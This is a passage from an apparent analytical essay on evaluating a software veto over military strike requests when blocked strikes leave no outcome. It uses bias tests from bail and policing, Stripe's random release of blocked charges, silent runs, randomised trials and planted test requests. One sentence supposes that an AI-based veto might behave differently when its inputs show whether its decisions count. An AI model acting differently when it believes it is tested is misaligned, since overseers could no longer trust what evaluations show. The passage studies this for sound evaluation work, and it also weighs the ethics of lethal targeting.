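| **Same bar:** block above 30% risk | Allows 440 at 5%; blocks 60 at 88% | Allows 360 at 5%; blocks 140 at 41% |
| **Stricter bar for B:** block above 50% for A, above 10% for B | Allows 400 at 3.5% and 40 at 20%; blocks 60 at 88% | Allows 360 at 5%; blocks 70 at 20% and 70 at 61% |

The veto in the lower row allows Army A's requests at 20% risk and blocks Army B's at the same risk. That is a plain double standard, but Army A's 400 safer requests bring its average risk back down to 5%.

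Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, combine the two tests and reach a verdict only when they agree. They prove that this verdict is correct under one main assumption, which is that the proportion of cases from one group either keeps rising or keeps falling as the estimated risk rises. Roughly, this means that good cases must be as hard to tell from bad ones in one group as in the other. Under that assumption at least one test is always right, though nobody knows which, so when the tests agree, both must be right.

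Gaebler and Goel applied the method to 2.8 million police stops by 56 agencies in California in 2022. In 33 agencies, officers searched Black people more often than white people and found contraband on them less often, which the combined test counts as discrimination. The same was true for Hispanic people in 32 agencies. The outcome test alone would have implied that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people, which contradicts most other research.

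The combined test is inconclusive for the two armies, because the block rates point to bias against Army B but the outcomes are equal. The tests would have agreed if only 7 of Army B's 360 strikes (about 2%) had been wrong. An inconclusive result doesn't clear the veto. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026), which applies the method to peer review, stresses that disagreement between the tests is not evidence of equal treatment.

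The assumption is also doubtful in a war. If Army A has drones over every target and Army B relies on reports from the ground, the veto can separate wrong requests from sound ones much better for Army A. Simoiu and colleagues show that such a difference can make the combined test identify the wrong group as the victim of bias. In one of their examples, officers search 71% of red drivers and 64% of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39% and 44% of those searches. Both tests suggest bias against red drivers. But if the risks of blue drivers are more spread out, the same four percentages can arise when officers are biased against blue drivers, searching them above a 25% risk and red drivers only above 30%.

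Simoiu and colleagues tried to estimate the bars directly, together with the spread of risks. Their threshold test assumes that officers search a driver whenever the estimated risk exceeds the bar for that driver's race. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops in North Carolina and found that infra-marginality did distort the outcome test there. But many combinations of bars and risks would produce the same search and success rates. To choose between them, the model assumes that each group's risks combine an effect of race with an effect of the police department, and it uses data from 100 departments. Gaebler and Goel object that the results of such a model depend heavily on its exact form. A force with one veto could at best use its sectors in place of departments.

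A sudden change in conditions can supply some of the missing information. *The Cross-Context Threshold Test* (Yuan and Ye, 2026) uses nightfall, which makes a pedestrian's race harder for officers to see but barely changes who is on the street. In simulations of 50 precincts, the standard threshold test missed many precincts with real bias. A version that held each group's risks constant across dusk found more of them, but estimated the bars less accurately. The equivalent for a veto might be a fault that removes the sender's name from all requests for a week. If Army B's block rate fell towards Army A's that week, and the requests were otherwise similar, the name was probably affecting the decisions. Engineers can also test this deliberately by submitting matched requests that differ only in the name.

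### How the base rate changes the answer

Neither test uses the base rate in each group, which determines how many sound strikes each army lost. If 15% of requests were wrong in both armies, each sent 75 wrong ones. Army A carried out 22 of its 75, so 53 of its 60 blocks were rightful and 7 were wrongful. Army B carried out 18, so 57 of its 140 blocks were rightful and 83 were wrongful. At the other extreme, if every block was rightful, the base rates were 16.4% and 31.6% and neither army lost a sound strike. The table adds a case in between:

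| | 15% wrong in both | 15% in A, 25% in B | 16.4% in A, 31.6% in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks, A and B | 7 and 83 | 7 and 33 | 0 and 0 |
| Share of sound requests blocked | 2% and 20% | 2% and 9% | 0% and 0% |
| Share of wrong requests allowed | 29% and 24% | 29% and 14% | 27% and 11% |

Even in the last column, the veto treated the armies differently, allowing 27% of Army A's wrong requests and only 11% of Army B's. No base rates would make both gaps disappear from this log. If the veto had blocked sound requests at the same rate for both armies, and likewise wrong requests, the equal 5% error rates among allowed strikes would mean that the armies had the same base rate. The veto would then have blocked the same share of each army's requests, but it blocked different shares.

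So the log proves that some gap exists, but not which one or how large. This also applies to the excellent veto in the militia example, which blocked no sound strikes but allowed 24 of the 44 wrong strikes in the south and only 16 of the 196 in the north. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) note the general result behind this, that an algorithm cannot satisfy several common definitions of fairness at once when base rates differ. A force therefore has to decide in advance which gap it minds more. An ally would complain about lost sound strikes, while people living under the strikes would care about the wrong ones the veto allowed.

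The base rate also can't show why a gap exists. The earlier table includes one veto that applies the same bar to both armies and another that applies a stricter bar to Army B. Both fit base rates of 15%, and each wrongly blocks 83 of Army B's requests. The first does so because it has poorer information about Army B's targets. Army B's troops suffer the same loss in both cases, but the first veto needs better intelligence, while the second needs a new rule.

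### Unequal treatment of equal risk in New York

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, made the comparison that a veto's evaluator would want. They studied 595,186 bail cases before 268 judges in New York City. Judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants, and the gap was 6.8 percentage points among cases from the same courtroom and period. Arnold and colleagues wanted to know how much of it would remain between white and Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be re-arrested if released. Their method has three steps:

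1. **Estimate the base rate for each race.** They extrapolated from lenient judges, as in the override example. Their most flexible version gave 34.6% for white defendants and 43.6% for Black defendants.
2. **Split the release rate.** The records show how many released defendants misbehaved and how many did not. Dividing each number by the total that the base rate implies gives the release rate among those who would misbehave and among those who would not.
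3. **Compare within each category.** They took the racial gap in both categories and averaged the two, weighted by how common each category is among all defendants.

The resulting gap was 4.2 points, so unequal treatment of people with equal risk accounted for 62% of the original 6.8-point racial difference in release, and differences in risk explained the rest. Two other ways of extrapolating put the share due to unequal treatment at 79%. Arnold and colleagues estimate that 87% of the judges released white defendants more readily than Black defendants of equal risk.

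By the same steps, with 15% of Army A's requests and 25% of Army B's wrong, the veto blocks Army B's sound requests 7.2 points more often than Army A's, and its wrong requests 14.9 points more often. One request in five is wrong overall, so weighting the two differences by 80% and 20% gives an average of 8.7 points, a little over half of the 16-point gap in block rates. This average counts the more frequent blocking of Army B's wrong requests as unequal treatment. A force that disagrees should report the two differences separately.

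The result may depend heavily on the extrapolated base rates. Arnold and colleagues tested this by working out the widest ranges the records allow, 20% to 44% for white defendants and 23% to 54% for Black defendants. If the white rate was 34.6%, the Black rate would have to reach 51.6% before the unequal treatment disappeared on average. That 17-point difference in risk would be nearly twice the 9 points they estimated.

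The New York records could support this conclusion because judges released 73% of defendants, and some released a much higher share. Without overrides, the two armies' log is much less informative. The weighted average ranges from about 1 point to just over 20 across the base rates consistent with the log. Even an average of 1 point would not show equal treatment, because the two gaps can offset each other. With base rates of 9% and 31.6%, for instance, the veto would block sound requests 8 points more often for Army A and wrong requests about 37 points more often for Army B.

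Arnold and colleagues also criticise outcome tests, including improved ones that compare only people at the margin. These tests check whether a judge applies a different bar to each race. A judge can apply the same bar to both and still release a smaller share of the Black defendants who would have behaved well, for instance because the judge correctly believes that Black defendants are riskier on average and takes that into account. Economists call this statistical discrimination. A judge can therefore pass an outcome test and still treat people of equal risk unequally.

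Adjusting for more features can also hide favouritism. When Arnold and colleagues compared only defendants with similar criminal records and charges, their estimate of the inequality fell by 17%, because part of the inequality came from how judges used those features. They compare this to a 1971 US Supreme Court case about an employer that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule applied to everyone, but it kept many Black workers out and had little to do with how well they did the job. If a veto blocks any request without drone video, and Army B has few drones, Army B will lose sound strikes. But the veto treats both armies' requests without video identically, so an analyst who adjusts for video will find no favouritism.

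Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2022), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, prove that outcome tests can mislead even when the analyst knows the marginal cases perfectly, if the decision-maker also weighs something the analyst doesn't observe. A test may then find bias where there is none, miss real bias, or get its direction wrong. For example, a veto might allow a strike on a missile launcher at up to a 30% risk of being wrong, but a strike on a truck only at up to 10%. If Army A faces most of the launchers, its marginal strikes will be wrong more often, even though the veto doesn't depend on which army requests the strike. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* argues that these tests still have a narrower use, because they can show that a decision-maker isn't ranking cases by an accurate prediction of the outcome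 it is supposed to consider.

Software evaluators have an advantage here because engineers can check whether the veto's rules mention a target's value. For bail, Arnold and colleagues could only repeat the analysis with different outcomes. The result was similar when they counted only missed court dates, but the gap rose from 4.2 to 6.8 points when they counted only arrests for violent crime. They also warn that if police re-arrest Black defendants more readily for the same conduct, their method overstates the risk these defendants pose and understates the discrimination. Uneven investigation of strikes would distort a comparison between regions in the same way.

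### Fairness and accuracy: results from 2026

Engineers who want to monitor favouritism continuously and correct the veto as they go can't rely only on the strikes that went ahead, though that would be the simplest method. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that equality among accepted cases does not guarantee equality overall. One common measure, the share of good cases that the decision-maker accepts, is always 100% among accepted cases, so it can't reveal unfairness there. Likewise, the veto blocked none of the sound strikes that went ahead, so by this measure it looks perfectly fair to both armies on those strikes alone.

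Valdrighi and colleagues also worked out that, when predictions replace the missing labels of blocked requests, the error in a group's estimated base rate equals its block rate multiplied by the average error of those predictions. Suppose a model underestimates the share of wrong requests among the blocked ones by the same 20 points for both armies. The veto blocked 12% of Army A's requests and 28% of Army B's, so the estimated base rate is 2.4 points too low for Army A and 5.6 points too low for Army B. An evaluator would therefore underestimate how much worse Army B's requests were and overstate the favouritism against it.

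They show that if the measured gap and this distortion are each below half of some limit, the true gap stays within that limit, at least for comparisons of base rates and of accuracy. They estimate the distortion from cases that earlier versions of the rule accepted, so the method can't cover a kind of strike that the veto has always blocked.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* gives a method that can sometimes find a better rule without any of the missing labels. The method assumes that the existing rule was right about every unlabelled case, which is the assumption least favourable to change. If another rule still makes fewer mistakes for both groups, without widening the difference in their block rates, it is better whatever the missing labels are.

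For example, suppose the veto blocks 40 requests of one kind from Army B, officers override 30 of the blocks, and 25 of those strikes prove sound. Even if the other 10 requests were all wrong, allowing all 40 would be correct 25 times, compared with 15 for blocking them. Allowing them would also narrow the gap in block rates. However, the method needs some labels of both sorts for every kind of request. It also measures fairness by how close the block rates are, so if Army B's requests really are worse, narrowing the gap could mean blocking Army A's sound strikes or allowing Army B's wrong ones.

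Favouritism can also enter through the records that engineers use to train a veto, and it can favour the group that was treated worse in those records. Rambachan and Roth analyse police who search Black pedestrians on weaker suspicion than white ones. Searches of Black pedestrians then find contraband less often, so an algorithm trained on the results learns that Black pedestrians carry less risk and recommends fewer searches of them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal, and it depends on the police having used information that isn't in the data.

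If officers demanded unusually good evidence from Army B before approving its strikes, few of the approved strikes would be wrong. A veto trained on the outcomes of those strikes would then be too lenient with Army B. A veto trained to imitate the officers' decisions, or trained on data that counted every refused strike as wrong, would instead be strict with Army B, as the officers were. Knowing that the officers were biased is therefore not enough to predict which army the veto will favour.

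Some evidence suggests that engineers can correct such a model without making it less accurate. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) estimated how an algorithm's inputs differed between white and Black New York defendants of equal risk, and removed those differences. The new algorithms no longer discriminated, and predicted misconduct better because they corrected for the missing outcomes.

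### Small groups and many comparisons

Comparing two armies with 500 requests each is an easy case. If an analyst divides the log by five types of target and four regions, each of the 20 cells holds about 50 requests, with 40 strikes carried out, 2 of them wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the error rate in such a cell runs from under 1% to about 17%, so a veto could be several times as lax in one cell as in another undetected.

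Even in New York, with nearly 600,000 cases, some subgroups were too small for precise estimates. Arnold and colleagues' estimates of unequal treatment ranged from 1.0 point for defendants charged with property offences to 10.7 points for those charged with violent ones, but the latter estimate was noisy.

The number of possible comparisons makes this worse. A log with ten yes-or-no fields has 180 subgroups that combine two of them, such as night strikes requested by Army B. If the veto is fair and an analyst tests each subgroup at the usual 5% level, about nine will look suspicious by chance. A stricter level removes most false alarms but also hides real favouritism in small groups. The force can limit the problem by naming the few comparisons it cares about most before anyone opens the log. It can then treat any other pattern as a lead to check on later requests.

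The choice of groups can also change the size of the measured disparity. When Arnold and colleagues compared non-Hispanic white defendants with everyone else, instead of white with Black defendants, the estimated unequal treatment rose from 4.2 points to 11.2. Some disparities appear only when the analyst combines two fields. Suppose each army sends 250 requests in the north and 250 in the south. The veto blocks 50 of Army A's requests in the north and 10 in the south, and does the reverse for Army B. Each army and each region has 60 blocks, so a report that lists armies and regions separately shows no imbalance. In the north, though, the veto blocks Army A five times as often as Army B.

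### Patterns that have no column in the log

All of these tests work only if somebody recorded the relevant feature. Suppose a veto protects one company's pipeline. In a year, 12 requests would damage it, and the veto blocks 10 of them, five from each army. The ten blocks are 5% of the year's total and add equally to both armies' block rates, so if the log has no field for the pipeline, none of the comparisons above would reveal the favouritism. Later outcomes are even harder to record because they may not be features of any single request. For example, a veto's blocks might happen to leave one militia in control of the river crossings by spring.

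Asking people what to look for helps, but they don't reliably choose the largest disparities. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) asked participants which cases of possible bias in AI agents most needed further review. Participants agreed only slightly with one another, and their collective priorities did not simply follow the size of the disparity. They gave cases about gender identity less priority than cases about race or political ideology, even when the agents had made unanimous decisions within gender groups. A force that let its officers choose the columns could overlook a large pattern for similar reasons, particularly if none of the officers represents the people affected.

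An evaluator can also start from the blocks by plotting all 200 on a map, listing who owns or controls each target, and looking for anything they share. Any 200 blocks will share something by chance, so the evaluator should look for patterns in one half of the year's blocks and test them on the other half. In the pipeline example, that would leave about five blocks to find the pattern and five to confirm it. A veto that protected a single militia leader might need to block only one or two strikes all year, too few to detect by comparing rates.

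## Silent runs, random release and randomised trials

Outages reveal the outcomes of blocked strikes only by accident, and overrides only when an officer chooses to release a strike. A force can also collect these outcomes deliberately by releasing a small random share of the strikes the veto blocks, running the veto silently so that it blocks nothing, or drawing lots to decide when the veto is on. All three designs involve carrying out strikes that the veto would have stopped, and some of those strikes will be wrong.

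### Releasing blocked strikes by lottery

The payments company Stripe faced the same problem with the credit-card charges that its fraud software blocked. In the 2018 talk *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, Manapat described a model that blocked every charge with a risk score above 50. A year after the launch, engineers trained a new model in the same way on newer data, and it performed much worse. The first model had blocked much of the fraud, so the newer data contained few examples of it. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, Senthil Nathan warned that models trained this way "forget" how to detect the fraud that earlier models blocked.

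The simplest remedy Manapat described is to let through 5% of the charges the model would have blocked, chosen at random. He illustrated it with invented figures for 1,000,000 charges:

| | Score of 50 or below | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Allowed | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Fraudulent among those allowed | 10,000 | 4,000 |

Each released charge represents 20 that scored above 50, so about 80,000 of the 100,000 high-scoring charges were fraudulent. Blocking them all would be right 80% of the time and would catch 80,000 of the 90,000 frauds, or 89%. The calculation needs no assumption about how blocked charges differ from allowed ones, because the charges were released at random. With overrides, an analyst has to guess how the officers chose which vetoes to override.

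Suppose a force releases the same 5% of the 200 strikes its veto blocks out of every 1,000 requests, and 6 of the 10 released strikes prove wrong. The best estimate is that 60% of the blocks were right, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%, or from 52 to 176 of the 200. The whole interval is above the threshold of 20 rightful blocks for a force that considers a wrong strike nine times as bad as the loss of a sound one. The threshold for a force that counts both errors equally is 100, which falls inside the interval.

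Stripe's example yields 5,000 labels at the same rate because it involves so many charges. To narrow the interval to about 10 points either way, the force would have to release about 90 blocked strikes, and around 55 of those strikes would be wrong. At ten releases a year, this would take nine years.

Manapat recommended concentrating the releases where the model's predictions are least certain. Stripe could let through many charges that score 51, fewer that score 60 and almost none that score 100, then weight each one by the inverse of its chance of release. He compared this to a risk team that lets engineers deliberately incur up to $10,000 a month in fraud losses. A force would instead set a limit on the number of wrong strikes, and it would learn more within that limit by concentrating the releases on borderline cases.

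Rare releases, however, carry very large weights. Suppose 100 of the 200 blocks are borderline and the force releases one in ten of them, but only one in 50 of the other 100, which are high-risk. Of the ten borderline strikes released, 4 are wrong, and each represents ten blocks, which gives 40. Both of the high-risk strikes released are wrong, and each represents 50 blocks, which gives 100. The estimate is therefore 140 rightful blocks, but it would have been 90 if one of those two high-risk strikes had been sound. Stripe had the same problem when its estimates jumped as single charges with very high weights entered or left the 90-day window.

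The lottery also has to treat connected events as one. A fraudster may try a card ten times in a row, so Manapat advised releasing or blocking the whole session. Officers can likewise resubmit a blocked strike. If each attempt has a separate 5% chance of release, a strike submitted up to ten times has a 40% chance of going ahead, and persistent officers' strikes will be overrepresented in the sample. The force would need to draw once for each target and keep to the result.

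### Whether a force could allow random release

Stripe or a merchant can absorb the money lost to a fraudulent charge. In the strike example, getting ten labels means carrying out six wrong strikes.

The main legal obstacle is the duty to take precautions. Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has signed but not ratified, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Whether a block makes this apparent depends on the reason for it and the software's record. If the veto blocks a strike because the coordinates match a hospital, a commander can check, and releasing the strike at random without checking would be hard to defend. An unexplained score from untested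 software is much weaker evidence against striking a target that several officers have approved.

The case for random release is therefore strongest when the veto is first introduced. Without the veto, the force would have carried out all of these strikes, so random release exposes nobody to more danger than the old practice did. Medical researchers justify randomised trials in a similar way, as long as experts are uncertain which treatment is better. But patients usually consent to a trial, unlike people living near a target. The argument also weakens as results come in. Once six of ten released strikes have proved wrong, a reasonable commander would have to treat the next block as a serious warning.

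A force could have a fresh officer review each strike that the lottery picks and release only those that pass. This would save some lives, but the released strikes would no longer be a random sample. If the reviewer stops five of ten strikes, and two of the five released prove wrong, then between two and seven of the ten were wrong, even before allowing for sampling error.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) uses a theoretical model to study how much of this exploration is worthwhile. In the model, a decision-maker faces a stream of cases that all look alike. Accepting a case brings a gain if it turns out well and a loss if it turns out badly. Rejecting it brings neither, and its outcome stays unknown. The decision-maker doesn't know what share of cases would turn out well and can learn this only by accepting some.

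The best policy depends on how much later cases count. If they count for steadily less, the decision-maker should accept leniently at first, become stricter as results accumulate, and stop accepting cases once results fall below a threshold. Stopping is permanent because rejected cases supply no evidence that could change the decision. If all cases count equally over an endless future, the decision-maker should always keep accepting some, however bad the results so far, because the losses from learning become negligible when spread over infinitely many cases.

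For strikes, the answer also depends on how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a force starts with no idea what share of blocked strikes are sound, considers every share equally likely, and gives each case 1% less weight than the one before. If a wrong strike is as bad as losing nine sound ones, then under Wei's rule the force releases none, because the expected harm of the first few releases exceeds anything it could gain from learning that its veto was poor. If the two errors are equally bad, it starts releasing blocked strikes. Wei considered only harms and benefits, not whether a force may risk strangers' lives to gain information.

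### What a silent run can measure

In a silent run, the veto receives every strike request and records what it would block, but blocks nothing. Hospitals already test software this way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that first ran in "shadow mode", where its results were hidden from radiologists and clinicians and reviewed afterwards. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, reports that silent trials in medicine differ widely in method and lack formal guidance.

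A silent run suits a veto particularly well, for a reason that follows from what a veto can do:

1. Without a veto, a strike goes ahead if officers approve it.
2. With a veto, a strike goes ahead if officers approve it and the veto does not block it.
3. If officers refuse a strike, it stops in both cases. If officers approve it and the veto would allow it, it goes ahead in both cases.
4. The two arrangements therefore differ only on strikes that officers approve and the veto would block.
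5. In a silent run the force carries out all of those strikes, so investigators can label every one.

Missing outcomes don't affect the comparison as long as officers send the same requests with or without the veto. D'Amour found the same in lending. Where software was stricter than the loan officers, he could check its decisions against the repayment records of loans they had approved.

Suppose the veto would have blocked 200 of 1,000 strikes in a silent run, and investigators find that 110 of those 200 strikes were wrong. Its precision, the share of its blocks that would have been right, is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 62%. If 40 of the other 800 strikes were wrong, the veto would have blocked 110 of 150 wrong strikes, or 73%. These are the figures for Veto B, which investigators could not distinguish from the excellent Veto A using the log alone.

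The same labels would settle the dispute between the two allied armies, because the force would no longer have to guess each army's base rate.

This works only if investigators look at the strikes. If they visit only the sites the veto flagged, they will learn its precision but not how many wrong strikes it missed. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) similarly warns that insurers who investigate only the most suspicious claims can learn the wrong signs of fraud. It therefore recommends choosing claims at random, with higher chances for more suspicious ones. A force that can't visit every site could choose sites that way and weight each finding by the inverse of its site's chance of selection.

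A silent run also causes harm, because the force carries out 110 wrong strikes that its own software had flagged. Unlike a lottery, it releases no strike that a working veto had stopped, since the force is only continuing its old practice. But if a commander sees the flags in time, the duty to cancel may apply, and the run is no longer silent. If the force seals the flags until after the strikes, it has arranged not to know something it could have known. That fits badly with the Nuremberg judges' view that a general cannot use his failure to ask for information as a defence.

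A force can reduce the number of wrong strikes carried out during a silent run in two ways. It can first use contraction to test the veto on stored requests from past operations, which requires complete files but no further strikes. It can also keep the run short. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as losing a sound one, the force needs to know only that more than 10% of the blocks would be right. Six wrong strikes among the first ten flagged would show this, because the lower end of the 95% interval is 26%. The veto would flag ten strikes in about 50 requests, so the force could set the run at that length beforehand and switch the veto on when it ends.

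### What changes when the veto goes live

Once the veto starts blocking strikes, the blocked ones no longer get labels. The silent run's results still describe the veto and the requests it received at the time, but both can change. The enemy may learn what the veto protects and move its launchers there. A veto built on an AI model might also behave differently if its inputs reveal whether its decisions count, so the live system should receive exactly the same inputs as the silent one.

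Officers may also change their behaviour because they know the veto will check their work. Suppose they grow careless and send 250 wrong requests instead of 150, along with the same 850 sound ones. If the veto still catches 73% of wrong strikes, it stops 183 and lets through 67, compared with 40 if the officers had stayed careful. That is still fewer than the 150 wrong strikes that would go ahead without the veto, and officers would have to send more than 560 wrong requests to cancel the benefit. But the share of blocks that were right would rise from 55% to 67%, so an evaluator who looked only at precision would think the system had improved.

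Psychologists call reduced effort in a team "social loafing", and the evidence suggests that it depends on who checks first. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports two experiments in which people searched images for rare targets. In each, about 20 people worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner inspecting after the other. When the second inspector couldn't see the first one's marks, neither slackened, though Cymek had expected both to. Second inspectors who could see the marks searched for less time.

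In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected circuit boards for defects, some alone and some after a robot had marked the defects it found. The robot missed five defects near the end. Students working alone found 4.2 of those five on average, and those working after the robot found 3.3, although they inspected almost the entire surface of the boards.

Officers check a strike before the software that can veto it does, and Cymek found no loafing among people who checked first. That is mildly reassuring, but those participants worked with another person on a laboratory task, over a short period. Officers who have watched software catch their mistakes for a year may behave differently. They may also come to treat the software's approval as protection against blame, as Albright's bail study suggests.

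A silent run can't measure any of this, because the officers have no working veto to rely on. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same point about medicine. Silent deployment can test a system's accuracy, speed and failure modes on incoming cases, but it cannot directly show whether the system reduces pathologists' workload or reporting time.

### Switching the veto on by lottery

To measure how officers respond, a force has to compare periods or units with a working veto to similar ones without it. If it assigns the veto at random, the two groups of proposed strikes will be alike on average. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, shows what such a trial can establish when some outcomes are unobserved in both groups.

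Suppose officers consider 2,400 proposed strikes, and a lottery puts half of them under a working veto:

| | Veto off | Veto on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Officers refuse | 200 | 100 |
| Veto blocks | 0 | 250 |
| Carried out and wrong | 150 | 60 |
| Carried out and sound | 850 | 790 |

The officers refuse fewer proposals when the veto is on, so they seem to rely on it. The trial shows that the veto prevented 90 wrong strikes, since 60 went ahead instead of 150. It also shows how many sound strikes the force lost, even though nobody has labels for the strikes that officers or the veto stopped. The lottery gives each group about the same number of sound proposals. If 850 of them went ahead without the veto and 790 with it, officers and the veto together must have stopped about 60 more than officers did alone.

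In general, if losing a sound strike is ℓ times as bad as carrying out a wrong one, then:

change in total harm = (change in wrong strikes carried out) − ℓ × (change in sound strikes carried out)

Here the difference is −90 + 60ℓ. If both errors count equally (ℓ = 1), the veto removes 30 errors per 1,200 proposals, or 2.5 percentage points. If a wrong strike is nine times as bad as a missed sound one (ℓ = 1/9), the veto removes the equivalent of about 83 wrong strikes. Both terms come from strikes that went ahead, so the trial identifies the difference exactly, apart from sampling error. It can't identify either group's total errors, because nobody knows how many of the 200 proposals that officers refused in the first group were sound.

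With equal weights, the margin of sampling error on the 2.5-point improvement is about 5 points either way, so this trial could not show that the veto helps. Reducing the margin to the size of the improvement would take about 10,000 proposals. With the nine-to-one weighting, the same 2,400 proposals show a clear benefit.

The trial can give only a range for the error rate of software that decides alone, because neither group contains strikes that such software chose. Suppose a program would approve 50 of the 200 proposals that officers refused while the veto was off. On those 50, it could make anywhere from 50 fewer errors than the officers to 50 more, a range of 100 in 1,200, or about 8 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to narrow this range by using both groups, since one may have allowed cases that the other stopped. The uncertainty matters little for a veto, which can't approve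 what officers refuse.

### The bail trial in Wisconsin

Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to their own experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which requires no deposit, or to set cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment program uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the assessment in a randomly chosen half of the cases. The published analysis covers interim data on 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the trial's cases.

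The assessment made little difference. Seeing it reduced the judge's disagreement with its recommendation from 30% of cases to about 24%. The judge's overall error rate did not change significantly for any of the three risks.

The range for the program deciding alone was narrow enough to show that it set unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly preferable if an unnecessary cash bail counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as a mistaken release. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. The data did not clearly favour the program at any weighting between 0.01 and 100. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the same information to Llama 3, an older language model, which was also too harsh.

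The main lesson for a veto is that advice and binding decisions can have very different effects. The judge could ignore a harsh recommendation, which limited both its harm and its benefit. Officers can't ignore a block unless they have an override, so a veto as harsh as this program would stop many sound strikes. A trial in which the software only advised officers would therefore not show what happens when it can block.

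### When one strike changes the next

Such a trial depends on two assumptions that are harder to defend in war. The first is that the veto affects the outcome only by deciding whether a strike goes ahead. Comparisons between officers also need this assumption. In the bail trial, arrested people therefore should not learn whether the judge had seen a recommendation. In a strike trial, the assumption could fail if the check delays a missile by a minute and a family walks into the street.

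The more serious assumption is that one case does not affect another. Statisticians call violations of this assumption "interference". Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed only first arrests to make the assumption more credible. A military force has no equivalent remedy, because a strike is meant to change what the enemy does next.

The best evidence on how far these effects reach comes from a study of Iraq. In *Causal inference with spatio-temporal data*, Papadogeorgou, Imai and colleagues (2022) studied 2,246 US airstrikes and 68,573 insurgent attacks between February 2007 and July 2008. They found that more airstrikes per day, sustained for as long as a month, may have led to more insurgent attacks. They also found some evidence that concentrating strikes on Baghdad pushed attacks to places up to 400 km away. The strikes were not randomly assigned, and the researchers cautioned that unmeasured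 factors could alter these results.

Mukaigawara, Imai and colleagues (2025) studied the same period in *Spatiotemporal Causal Inference with Arbitrary Spillover and Carryover Effects*. They estimated that raising the number of strikes from one a day to between two and six, for one to two weeks, added between 7.5 and 26 small-arms attacks a day. The increase became statistically significant only after about nine days. Around 70% of it occurred within 10 km of a major road. They interpret this as insurgents seeking out US patrols to show they could still fight.

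These effects would feed back into a trial, because most of the airstrikes in Iraq were responses to insurgent attacks. Suppose every ten strikes provoke one new request two weeks later. The force randomly turns the veto on or off for each of 2,000 requests, and 1,000 strikes go ahead with the veto off and 800 with it on. Together, these 1,800 strikes provoke 180 new requests, which are also randomised, 90 to each group. The trial would show no effect on later requests, although a veto that was always on would have reduced them by a fifth compared with no veto.

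Interference can also change whether a particular strike is wrong. If Monday's strike drives fighters out of a building and a displaced family moves in, Tuesday's strike on the same building becomes wrong. Blocks can affect other requests too. A blocked strike leaves ammunition for another one, and officers may resubmit the blocked request the next day, when the veto happens to be off.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole regions or periods. But if attacks can move 400 km, a veto in one region can affect its neighbours, and if the response takes up to two weeks, the effects of one short period can carry over into the next. A force might instead draw lots every four weeks to decide whether the veto is on or off for the whole country, and use only the last two weeks of each block. That would give 13 observations a year instead of 2,000.

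Papadogeorgou and colleagues developed a method for this situation. It treats each day's strikes across the country as a single map and estimates how many attacks would follow if the force drew its strikes from a different pattern. Days on which the actual strikes resembled that pattern get more weight. The method allows for interference, meaning that any strike can affect later attacks anywhere. *Exhaustive adjustment-set selection and causal effects for distribution-valued outcomes* (2026) proposes a different method that assumes no interference, but acknowledges that this assumption would be untenable for Iraq, where strikes recurred daily and their effects spread over kilometres. Allowing for interference requires analysts to model correctly where and when strikes occur. A lottery would help, since the force would know the exact chance that the veto was on in each period.

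The effect of a veto on the course of a war would probably be too small to detect. US forces in Iraq carried out about 4.5 airstrikes a day in the period studied, so a veto that blocked a fifth of them would have prevented about one a day. If each additional daily strike adds about five small-arms attacks, as the top of Mukaigawara and colleagues' range implies, the veto would have prevented about five attacks a day, when Iraq averaged 137 attacks of all kinds a day.

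## Planted test requests and the veto's stated reasons

Silent runs, lotteries and trials get their labels from real strikes, and some of those strikes kill people who should have been spared. An examiner can avoid this by writing the strike request. If the request targets a building known to be a school, the right decision is to block it, and the examiner can check whether the veto does so without anyone carrying out a strike.

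### Requests with a known answer

A force can run planted requests through a copy of the software or insert them among the real requests sent to the working veto. The second method is the better test, but a planted request that the veto wrongly allows will move on towards the firing unit, so something after the veto has to recognise it and stop it. The veto must not have access to whatever marks the request as a test.

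Examiners have to plant sound requests as well as wrong ones, because a veto that blocked everything would pass any test made only of wrong requests. Suppose they plant 100 of each, and the veto blocks 95 of the wrong requests and 10 of the sound ones. About 90% of its blocks in the test are right, but that figure depends on the even mix of requests. If only 15% of real requests are wrong and the veto blocks each kind at the same rate as in the test, about 63% of its real blocks are right.

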